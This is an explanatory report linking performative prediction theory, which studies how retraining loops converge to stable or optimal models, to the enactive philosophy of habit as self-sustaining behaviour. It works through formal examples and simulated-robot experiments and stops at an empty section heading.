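# Do retraining loops sustain themselves? Performative prediction and the enactive theory of habit

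## What is a deployment feedback loop, and why ask whether it sustains itself?

In a deployment feedback loop, an organisation uses a predictive model, the model's outputs change what people do, and records of their behaviour become training data for the next version. Recommender systems, credit scoring and traffic forecasting all run in such loops. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory from 2020, studies them mathematically. Its central object is the performatively stable point, a model that does not change when its owners retrain it on the data its use produced.

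Enactive philosophers, who explain minds through the self-maintaining activity of living bodies, have separately developed an account of self-sustaining patterns. Habit is one of their main cases. They hold that a habit lasts because performing it maintains the mechanisms that produce it. It can also lapse, so some things are good or bad for the habit itself, whatever anyone intended. A model that shapes the data it is retrained on looks much like such a habit, but no one seems to have published work on whether the resemblance holds up.

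### Once round the loop

A short-video platform, for example, uses a model trained on past viewing to predict how many seconds a visitor will watch each video it might show next. *DADF* (2026), a paper on predicting watch time, describes it as a central target for such platforms because it separates a brief skip from sustained viewing in a way that clicks and likes cannot. The platform ranks the videos partly by predicted watch time and shows the visitor the highest-ranked ones. The visitor watches some of them, and the platform logs for how long. Engineers later train a new model on the log and deploy it in place of the old one, and its predictions help determine the next ranking.

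The evidence for the separate links in the loop is uneven. There is good evidence that an item's position changes what people choose, though the cleanest number comes from search advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an estimate by Narayanan and Kalyanam that showing an advertisement in the first display slot instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% more than the second slot's average rate. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) examines how viewing affects later recommendations. In its audit with simulated viewers, differences of between 3 and 60 seconds of viewing produced large and persistent shifts in what the service offered next. Trending videos or the time of day may have influenced some of those recommendation paths. Outside auditors also cannot tell whether a model has been retrained or the same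 model has received a new viewing history.

Engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, observed the full feedback loop in their own system. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that after they began ranking images with a learned model, the training data from the following months reflected engagement only with images that this model had already ranked highly. They then used a small share of traffic to show visitors a random sample of candidate images in random order, and trained new models on that data alone. These models performed better, even though they were trained on far less data.

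Pinterest's trouble lay in *which* items reached the log. A ranking can also change *how long* people watch the items that do reach it, and the theory is at its clearest on this second effect. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the watch-time platform as an example and writes the average outcome as

E[Y | X] = s(X) + b·f(X).

Here X describes a video, Y is the time a visitor spends on it, and f(X) is the deployed model's prediction. The stable signal s(X) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The feedback strength b is the weight of the prediction in the outcome, which it affects here because videos with high predictions are displayed more prominently. Hardt proves that showing one video more often than another does not change the best prediction for either, provided that every kind of video keeps some chance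 of appearing and the model can fit each kind separately. The low-ranked images at Pinterest seem to have lost that chance.

Suppose s is 12 seconds and b is 0.4 for some video. If the current model predicts 5 seconds, people watch for 12 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 on average. The next model, fitted to that record, predicts 14, and people watch for 17.6. The one after predicts 17.6, and they watch for 19.04. The predictions settle at 20, because 12 + 0.4 × 20 = 20. The video accounts for 12 of those 20 seconds and the prediction for 8, but an engineer who looks only at the log of the settled system sees correct predictions. The engineer can separate the two parts only while the predictions are still changing. The prediction rose first by 9 seconds and then by 3.6, and 3.6 divided by 9 is b. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough for this calculation.

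### Performativity

Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it.

When b is positive, as on the video platform, a higher prediction raises the outcome, and the influence is self-fulfilling. A negative b makes the influence self-negating, and the usual example is a traffic forecast. A navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers turn onto it, and the road fills up. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) describes simulations with routes from four services, including Google Maps and TomTom. As a larger share of simulated drivers followed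 the recommendations, traffic concentrated on fewer roads, and in heavy traffic the emissions savings seen at low adoption shrank, disappeared or reversed. These results concern road use and emissions, so they are more direct evidence that recommending a road can crowd it than they are of any claim about forecast error.

Both signs of feedback occur in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares a model that predicts death with one that predicts readmission to hospital. A prediction of likely death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A prediction of likely readmission can prompt follow-up care that prevents it.

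### The formal objects

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one distribution, D, which stays the same whichever model someone deploys. The task is to find the model parameters θ that minimize Risk(θ, D), the model's average loss (its error by some chosen measure) on data from D.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field when it first appeared in 2020, replaced the single distribution with a distribution map: a function D(θ) that gives the data distribution produced when the model with parameters θ is in use. The performative risk of a model is then its loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

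PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters now appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the second appearance. Retraining, or repeated risk minimization in the technical literature, ignores it. At each round the platform holds the latest data still and finds the best fit to them:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

A performatively stable point is a θ that this step leaves unchanged, because the model is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal point is the θ with the lowest performative risk.

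The stable and optimal points can differ even in a simple coin toss, which Perdomo and colleagues use as their example. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + bθX, where μ is the bias the coin would have anyway. With squared error as the loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − b) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2b). If μ and b are both 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.25, so for X = +1 it predicts heads 75% of the time, and 75% of tosses land heads. The optimal model has θ = 1/3, so for X = +1 it predicts 83%, but only 77% land heads. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. One round of retraining would lower θ from 1/3 to 0.27.

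In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They also point out that one can certify a stable point by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and checking whether any other model does better. Certifying an optimal point would require knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. They compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at such a point never give a reason to change the model.

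The basic theory assumes that the distribution map does not depend on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. This assumption will matter a good deal later in the report, and extensions of the theory relax it.

### From economic forecasts to machine learning

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. A forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes escaping Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty should foresee that too, and so on without end.

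Merton (1948) gave the sociologist's version, and coined the phrase, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. By contrast, he remarks, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Merton restricted the term to prophecies that begin false and become true through the behaviour they provoke, and mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. He also observed that the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start, and the engineer who reads 20 seconds in the log is in much the same position.

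Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts in the same year, gave Morgenstern a mathematical answer. They asked whether a public prediction, one that people hear and react to, can still come true. Put predictions and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces p. R(0) cannot lie below 0, and R(1) cannot lie above 1. If R is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the announced figure, so a correct public prediction exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to find it the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Continuity can also fail. When a lender refuses everyone above a cut-off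 score, a slight shift in the model makes the data jump, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that stable points may not exist under such thresholds.

Perdomo and colleagues extended the question from one forecast about a whole economy to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They also showed how to avoid having to know R. A platform that retrains does not need an explicit distribution map. It deploys a model, observes the resulting data, and fits the model again. Under suitable conditions this procedure reaches a stable point by itself, and they describe retraining as "a natural equilibrating dynamic rather than a nuisance".

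### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactive philosophers start from the living cell, which continually produces the components that produce it, and generalize to what they call autonomous systems. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* quotes a standard definition of such a system as several processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious circumstances". Precarious here means that the processes would run down if the activity that sustains them stopped. A cell would then fall apart, unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything.

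Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, extend the idea to behaviour and compare a habit to a trail across a field. Walking wears down the grass, which leads more people to walk there, and the trail lasts as long as people use it. On the enactive view, such a pattern has a standard of its own, set by what it needs in order to continue. *Bringing Forth Within* describes this standard in terms of boundaries of viability: a habit depends on conditions such as a rate of repetition and suitable surroundings, and these requirements determine what has to happen for it to survive. No designer sets this standard, and *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* contrasts it with the "externally imposed norms" within which robots ordinarily imitate intelligent behaviour.

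### Two readings of a stable point

A stable point could be a self-sustaining pattern in this sense. The deployed model influences viewing behaviour, and retraining on that behaviour produces the same model again. In the worked example, 8 of the 20 seconds of viewing occur only because the model predicts 20. Prominence leads people to watch, and their watching maintains the prominence, much as a trail in the grass attracts the walkers who keep it worn.

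Alternatively, a stable point could be only an equilibrium of an optimization that somebody set up from outside. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, characterize stable equilibria as solutions in which models shape the data so that their own predictions "look optimal in hindsight". But the platform chose the loss function that defines "optimal" and decided which data to log, and its engineers schedule the retraining. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, just as a marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable without doing anything to stay there.

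Which reading is right affects where one would look to change a loop. If the second is right, the loss, the data and the public's response fully determine the outcome, so changing them changes the loop. If the first is right, the loop also has conditions of its own to meet, and it could fail to meet them even while meeting the platform's standard.

Four tests, adapted from what enactive writers require of a habit, help decide whether a loop sustains itself. The first is whether the pattern depends on its own past. A trail does, because it lies where people walked before, but the watch-time example reaches 20 seconds from any starting prediction. The second is whether the pattern can die, meaning that past some limit it cannot recover unless its surroundings change. The third is whether its measure of success arises from its own activity, as a habit's must. A loss function appears to come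 from elsewhere. The fourth and most demanding test is self-regulation, the capacity to detect a drift towards that limit and act against it. At Pinterest, it was the engineers who detected the drift and introduced randomized traffic to counter it.

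## When does repeated retraining settle, and where?

In the watch-time example, the predictions settled at 20 seconds whatever the first model predicted. Perdomo and colleagues proved that many feedback loops behave this way, provided the public's response to the model is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss. Plenty of real loops do not meet that condition, and much of the later theory is about what retraining does in them.

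### The convergence theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions about the loss and one about the public. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that its graph against the parameters θ curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. Such a graph has a single lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from that point. The loss must also be β-smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data point moves by one unit. The loss therefore has no kinks, and a small change in the data can't change its slope sharply.

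The third assumption is that the distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that deploying a model one unit away from the current one shifts the data by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the earth mover's distance. If we picture each distribution as a heap of sand, this distance is the least work (the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves) needed to turn one heap into the other.

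Under these assumptions, retraining converges to a unique stable point whenever ε is below γ/β. This follows from comparing two models a distance r apart, each retrained on its own data. The two data sets differ by at most εr. Because the loss is β-smooth, swapping one data set for the other changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr at any point. The best fit to the first data set has slope zero there, so its slope on the second data set is at most βεr. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance from the lowest point, so the two best fits are at most βεr/γ apart.

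One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one model then stays unchanged under retraining, and repeated rounds converge to it from any starting model. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the watch-time example, ε is the feedback strength, 0.4. The gap to the stable point shrinks from 15 seconds to 6, then 2.4, then 0.96, and about 1% of it remains after five rounds.

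This version of the theorem assumes that engineers see the whole distribution and find the exact best fit each time. Perdomo and colleagues also prove versions in which engineers take a single gradient step per round or work from finite samples. With finite samples, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point and stays there, though the number of samples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

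Neural networks do not satisfy the first assumption, since their loss is not convex in their weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by measuring distances between predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. But their approach needs a stricter limit on the public's response, based on a measure of difference called the χ² divergence. This is finite only if every kind of case that occurs under one model can also occur under the other. Pinterest's training log, which lost the low-ranked images, seems to break that requirement. Where the conditions hold, retraining converges to stable predictions, or to a small neighbourhood of them if the set of functions the network can represent is not convex.

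### What goes wrong without each condition

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is y·θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. If the current θ is positive, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next best fit is +1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and +1 forever, although 0 is a stable point. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is always at one end of the range and moves to the other end when the slope changes sign, however small the slope is. Retraining can also alternate when the loss is strongly convex but has a kink. In their second counterexample, which has such a loss, it alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

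The third case uses squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to θ, so no stable point exists. If ε is 2, there is a stable point at −1, but a model that starts at 0 moves to 1, 3, 7 and 15, further from the stable point each time.

These examples show that the theorem's conditions can't be weakened without assuming something else, but some loops with ε above γ/β still settle. Suppose a higher prediction for video A draws viewers who go on to watch video B, so that each extra second predicted for A adds two seconds of viewing to B, and there is no other feedback. Changing the model by one unit can then shift the data by two, which violates the condition. Yet A's prediction is right after one round and B's after two, because the effect never comes back to A. Hardt gives the exact criterion for linear feedback among finitely many predictions: retraining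 converges from every start if and only if every eigenvalue of the feedback matrix has magnitude less than 1. Roughly, this means that effects shrink as they go round the loop.

### Stable points that are not optimal

The theorem says where retraining ends, but not whether a better model exists. For the biased coin of Perdomo and colleagues, with its own bias μ and feedback strength b, the average squared error of a deployed model works out as

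PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2b)θ².

The optimal model is the lowest point of this curve. Retraining stops elsewhere because it holds the data fixed while it searches. It follows the slope 2θ − 2(μ + bθ), but the full slope of the performative risk has another term, −2bθ. This term is the gain from steering, and a learner that anticipated its own effect on the coin would include it.

With μ and b both 0.2, the stable model's error is 0.1875, all of it from the randomness of the coin. The optimal model's overconfidence adds 0.0044 to its error, but the coin is more lopsided, which lowers the error from randomness to 0.1789. Its total error is 0.1833.

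Weak feedback keeps the two points close. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. When feedback is strong, this bound allows a large gap, and the stable point can be the worst model available. This happens in the coin example when μ = 0, b = 0.6 and θ is limited to values between −1/2 and 1/2, which is stronger feedback than Perdomo and colleagues allow in their example. The performative risk is then 1/4 − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 each round, so every model converges to θ = 0. The forecast there is always 50% and the error is 0.25, compared with 0.2 at θ = 1/2.

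Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, similarly proves that a predictor can pass a very demanding calibration test on the data it produces and still have the highest possible performative risk. To pass the test, the predictor must have no systematic error, however the cases are grouped by their features and predictions.

The stable prediction can also be the optimal one. The two differ in the coin example because the model affects how random the outcome is. If the prediction in the watch-time model shifts the average viewing time but not the scatter around it, steering brings no gain, and the two coincide under squared error.

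### Strong feedback and stable signals

On a platform where most clicks depend on what the ranking displays, feedback is not weak. Hardt asks what retraining does there, and adds a regularization penalty to the watch-time model. Each round minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, which pulls predictions towards zero. The best fit for each video is then

f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ),

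where f(t) is the prediction in round t, s is the stable signal and b is the feedback strength. The predictions converge if and only if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the value they approach is s/(1 + δ − b). With s = 5 seconds, four runs go as follows.

| Feedback and penalty | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, δ = 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
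| b = 0.5, δ = 0 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 10 |
| b = 1.2, δ = 0 | 2 | 7.4 | 13.9 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 42.2 | none |
| b = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | 2 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 16.7 |

The first two runs start with models that predict 2 seconds and 30 seconds. The 28-second difference halves each round, and after ten rounds it is less than 0.03 seconds. Someone who saw only the settled predictions could not tell which model the platform had started with. In every contracting loop, the influence of the starting model fades in this way, which will count against the comparison with a trail.

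The effect of the starting model can also fade when the environment keeps changing. Hardt lets s and b vary from round to round and shows that two loops with different starting models still converge on each other, as long as the absolute value of b never exceeds a fixed bound that is less than 1 + δ. For example, if viewing habits follow a weekly cycle, the predictions settle into the same weekly cycle regardless of the first model.

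In the third run, b is above 1 and every extra second predicted produces more than a second of extra viewing, so the predictions climb without limit. The penalty of 0.5 in the fourth run restores convergence, but the model settles on a prediction of 16.7 seconds, while people watch for 5 + 1.2 × 16.7 = 25 on average. The prediction is a third too low, and the loop holds steady only because the penalty prevents the engineers' procedure from correcting the error. A heavier penalty increases the relative error. With δ = 2.4, the prediction settles at 2.3 seconds while people watch for 7.7.

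So the limit of a penalized loop is not a stable point of the original loss. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the stable point from that limit. For b = 1.2, the formula yields −25 seconds, which solves the equation f = 5 + 1.2f but cannot be a viewing time.

Negative feedback, as in traffic forecasts, makes the predictions overshoot. With s = 5, b = −0.5 and no penalty, a first prediction of 2 leads to 4, then 3, 3.5 and 3.25, and the predictions settle at about 3.3. With the same s and first prediction, they alternate between 2 and 3 forever at b = −1, and the swings grow when b is below −1.

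Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of items by their stable signals but not their absolute numbers. This holds if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Otherwise each item settles at its own s/(1 − b), as Hardt also notes, and the order can change. For example, a video with a stable signal of 10 seconds and feedback of 0.2 settles at 12.5 seconds, while one with a signal of 8 seconds and feedback of 0.5 settles at 16 seconds and ranks above it. The same recursion applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models, where a fixed share of real text in each round is enough to bring the model back to the real distribution.

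### When only the ranking matters

A platform that uses predictions only to rank videos can discard their overall scale. In Hardt's normalized version, engineers rescale the whole list of predictions to a fixed length after every round and deploy the result. This preserves only the list's direction, meaning the proportions between the predictions. Hardt proves that this direction converges to that of the stable signal under positive feedback of any strength b, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction. If the signal has strength a, the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal is multiplied by at most b/(a + b) each round.

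Suppose there are two videos, A and B. The stable signal favours only A, with strength 1, and the feedback has strength 9, which roughly matches Hardt's illustration of a click that is 90% ranking and 10% quality. The first model puts all its weight on B. Each round, the feedback preserves the current proportions of A and B, and the signal adds a small push towards A. Rescaling stops the feedback from growing so large that later pushes have little effect. A overtakes B within nine rounds, and after 44 rounds the model is within about one degree of the signal.

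Here too the result depends on the feedback being equally strong for each video. Suppose the feedback strength is 1 for A and still 9 for B. If the first model's prediction for B is slightly positive, the loop ends up predicting about eight times as much for B as for A. If it is slightly negative, B ends up at about minus eight times A. (Predictions can be negative if the platform measures them against an average.) Hardt's extension to unequal feedback does not cover this case, because it would require B's feedback to stay below 2. Where a rescaled loop ends up can therefore depend on where it started, which is never true of a contracting loop.

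### No stable point, or none that anyone can find

All of these loops respond smoothly to the model. Threshold decisions, such as a lender's cut-off score, break that smoothness, and Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example. The model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is below. The best fit to an outcome of 0 is θ = 0, which changes the outcome to 1. The best fit to that is θ = 1, which changes the outcome back to 0. Retraining therefore alternates for ever and has no stable point, although there is an optimal point at θ = 1/2. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence of a similar jump in Wisconsin public schools, where pupils predicted to be unlikely to graduate could receive extra help, and the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cut-off.

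If the public responds continuously, a stable point exists under mild conditions, no matter how strong the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for convex losses when the parameters are bounded, using an argument related to the one Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts. The bounds are important. If the platform in the third run of the table caps its predictions at 60 seconds, they climb to 60 and stay there, because no permitted prediction fits the data better.

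A stable point can be hard to find even when one exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that computing an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when the contraction factor εβ/γ, which they call ρ, is above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions but have no known fast general method, and its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game. The problem becomes hard abruptly, once ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the error one will accept. An efficient algorithm still exists when the excess is much smaller. The paper also proves that any method that learns about the loop only by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

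Their hard cases include squared error with a linear response, which seems to conflict with Hardt's simple formulas. The difference comes from the bounds on the parameters. Without bounds, a computer can quickly find the stable point by solving a system of linear equations. In the hard cases, every parameter must stay between 0 and 1, and the difficulty is working out which ones end up at 0 or 1. The result also concerns the worst case in many dimensions, so it does not imply that a typical recommender's stable point is hard to compute. Adding a penalty can always push ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the equilibria that mattered, much as the heavy penalty above replaced a viewing time of 7.7 seconds with a prediction of 2.3.

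### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the platform choose at random among several models each time it makes a prediction. People respond to the prediction they receive. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

No-regret learning algorithms can find such a mixture. Over many rounds, their average loss comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. The guarantee therefore also holds for a public that responds in an unknown way, with or without jumps. As a result, an equal mixture of all the models deployed over T rounds is stable up to an error equal to the total regret divided by T. For strongly convex losses, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only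 the latest batch, is itself a no-regret algorithm, and the error shrinks roughly as log(T)/T.

In the threshold example, the best fit to all past data is the average of the outcomes so far. If the first model is above 1/2, the next ones are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. No single model does better than 1/2 on the combined record, which is half zeros and half ones. But this is a weaker kind of settling than the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues describes, because the outcome still flips between 0 and 1 every round, and an engineer who looked only at the latest batch would always want to change the model.

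*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a later paper by the same two researchers, clarifies in what sense stable mixtures always exist. If the loss is convex, some mixture is as close to stable as one likes, though a perfectly stable one may not exist. Without convexity, even approximate stability can be impossible. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs fewer deployments, which are often the bottleneck because a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day yet deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments it needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. When ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters across the mixture it finds gives a single model that is stable in the original sense.

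### Populations with memory and several learners

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let new data depend on the population's previous state as well as on the current model, whereas the basic theory assumes that earlier deployments have no lasting effect. For instance, loan applicants adjust their finances from the position they reached under the last model, and some groups hear about a new model later than others. In this setting, an equilibrium is a stable pair of a population state and a model, where the state stays the same under the model and the model is the best fit to that state.

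Memory makes convergence harder. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the new outcome is 1 + ε·(old outcome) + ε·θ, and the loss is squared error. The retrained model equals the latest outcome, so each round turns θ into 1 + 2εθ. Retraining therefore converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas the theorem for populations without memory requires only that ε be below 1. With ε = 0.4, the model and the outcome both settle at 5 from any start, so a population with memory does not necessarily preserve a trace of the first model. With ε = 0.6, they grow without limit. Brown and colleagues also consider waiting for the population to settle before each refit. When groups respond with different delays, this takes about as many rounds of deployment as refitting every round, but fewer refits.

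Several learners can disturb one another in a similar way. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) model investment funds that all predict the same price, where each prediction pushes the price the opposite way. In each round, the funds adjust their models in small multiplicative steps instead of refitting them completely. If the steps are small enough relative to the funds' combined influence, the models converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. For any fixed step size, however, there are settings in which a large enough combined influence produces chaos. There are then uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Adding funds can cause this however small their steps are, and a single fund with enough influence can cause it alone. The outcome of such a loop depends on its starting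 model, but the loop never settles into a pattern that could preserve the starting model's influence.

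## What makes a habit self-sustaining in enactive theory?

Enactive writers often use the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran's definition, on which a pattern of behaviour is a habit when its stability is "dynamically coupled with the stability of the mechanisms generating it". Looking right before stepping off a British kerb is an example. Each look strengthens the nervous pathways that produce it, and those pathways make the person look right again at the next kerb. If the person stopped looking, the pathways would weaken, and if they weakened, the looking would stop. The habit also depends on the traffic, since it works on British roads but fails in France, where the nearest cars come from the left.

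How closely a retraining loop resembles such a habit depends on what keeps the habit going, which enactive researchers have studied by building simulated robots.

### Habit as a response probability

Egbert and Barandiaran contrast this definition with the one psychology inherited from behaviourism, in which a habit is a correlation between a stimulus and the probability of a response. On this view, a smoker's habit is a high probability of lighting up when they smell coffee. Neuroscientists often add that a habit does not respond to changes in the behaviour's value. For example, a rat that lacks salt may run down its familiar path to water and ignore one that leads to saltier water.

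Repetition matters on both accounts. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of exercise, from the early 20th century, states that a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation the more often the two occur together. The accounts differ in what else the theorist has to supply. To define a response probability, the theorist has to list the stimuli and responses in advance, and formal models of habit often add a reward signal that scores the results of behaviour. Egbert and Barandiaran use none of these. Their robots have only a continuous flow of sensor readings and motor settings, and any recognizable unit of behaviour has to form within that flow without being scored. In retraining, by contrast, a loss function scores every candidate model.

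The accounts also differ on where a habit is located. *Attention is all they need* (2024), a paper on the political economy of attention, contrasts an associationist tradition, which breaks habits into separate elements, with an organicist one, which treats them as networks of processes that have to adjust to one another. Enactive philosophers belong to the organicist tradition, in which the brain, the body and the environment together support a habit.

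### Nodes, weights and steering

Egbert and Barandiaran call their robot's controller an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. At each moment, the state of a robot with one sensor and one motor is a pair of numbers, and its behaviour traces a path through the plane of all such pairs. The medium is a rule that determines how the motor setting changes next in each state. It is deformable because the robot's behaviour alters the rule, and iterant because the alterations favour paths the robot has already taken. The medium corresponds to the grass in the comparison with a trail across a field.

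The program stores the rule as nodes. Each node records a position (a state the robot has been in), a velocity (how the sensor and motor were changing at the time) and a weight, which starts at 0. As the robot moves, the program creates new nodes where existing ones are sparse or have low weights. A new node has no effect for its first 10 time units, because otherwise the robot's latest movement would mask the influence of its earlier ones.

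The weight changes at the rate

−1 + 10·d,

where d measures how close the robot's current state is to the node. If the range of every sensor and motor runs from 0 to 1, d is 1 when the robot's state is exactly at the node, 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and practically 0 at a distance of 0.1. A node therefore loses one unit of weight per time unit while the robot is elsewhere, and gains nine while the robot's state is right on it. To break even, it needs a direct hit for a tenth of the time, or longer periods of near misses.

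A node's weight w determines its influence on the motors, which equals 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w)). The influence is 1 for a new node and approaches 2 for a node that the robot keeps revisiting. Without visits, it falls to 0.5 after about 440 time units and to 0.15 after 1,000.

At each moment, the motors follow an average over all the active nodes, in which close and heavy nodes count most. Each node contributes the motor change it recorded, plus a pull towards its own position, which brings the robot back onto the familiar path. The program controls only the motors. The sensor readings change because the robot moves through its surroundings, so the surroundings help determine which path it can follow.

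The medium averages the influence of nearby nodes, so a faded node still steers the robot if no stronger ones are nearby. It is outweighed only when the robot passes through the same states in a different way and leaves fresh nodes there. If the robot keeps to its old path, fresh nodes can replace the faded ones along it. Under these equations, a pattern could therefore outlast every node it began with, as a cell outlasts its molecules.

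### The robot and the light

In the first experiment with a light, the robot moves along a line with a lamp at position 0 and senses only brightness. It starts at −2.5. For 20 time units, the experimenters impose a motor setting of cos(t/2)/2, which makes the robot swing between −3.5 and −1.5 a little over one and a half times. They then let the medium control the robot, which keeps swinging with about the same amplitude, frequency and distance from the lamp. At time 35, they move the robot back to where it started. This gives it an unfamiliar combination of brightness and motor setting, but it quickly returns to the same swing.

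This recovery shows that the medium can re-create a path and correct departures from it, but it does not yet show that the swinging sustains itself. At time 35, even a node the robot had never revisited would still have about 96% of its original influence, so the nodes from the training period could have produced the swing without any upkeep.

Egbert and Barandiaran find their first clear case of a self-maintaining pattern in a longer experiment. Each robot has two wheels and two directional light sensors, and moves around a flat arena. For the first 100 time units a fixed controller drives it. Some robots approach the light directly, some weave towards it, and others steer away from it. The medium then takes over, and every 50 time units the experimenters move each robot to a random place. The robots still tend to do what they did in training, including weaving, even after their nodes would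 have stopped being effective without visits. The nodes remain effective because they lead the robot back through the states where they lie, and its return renews them.

These robots have the same body, equations and light, and differ only in what they did during training. Yet some end up near the light and others far from it. In a contracting retraining loop, such a difference would fade.

A habit can also form without training. In another experiment, the program started with 5,000 nodes laid along random paths, and the robot developed repeated patterns of movement. Egbert and Barandiaran sorted these by eye into five kinds, one of which was a square with rounded corners traced around the light. All five kept the robot within a certain range of the light, although robots with other random starting nodes developed habits of staying away from it.

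Not every pattern of behavior can become a habit. If the experimenters imposed wide swings for a while and then narrow ones, the robot could not learn to switch, because the switch depends on elapsed time and the nodes record only sensor and motor states. Some habits also bring about their own end. One robot turned in a tight loop that took it slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached states where other nodes took over.

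If something prevents the robot from performing a pattern at all, the nodes are not reinforced and the habit eventually disappears. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore define a habit as including its nodes, the repeated movements, and the regularities of the surroundings through which those movements renew the nodes. Barandiaran and Egbert have also studied such survival conditions in a simulated protocell, where a limit is easier to locate.

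### Several habits in one robot

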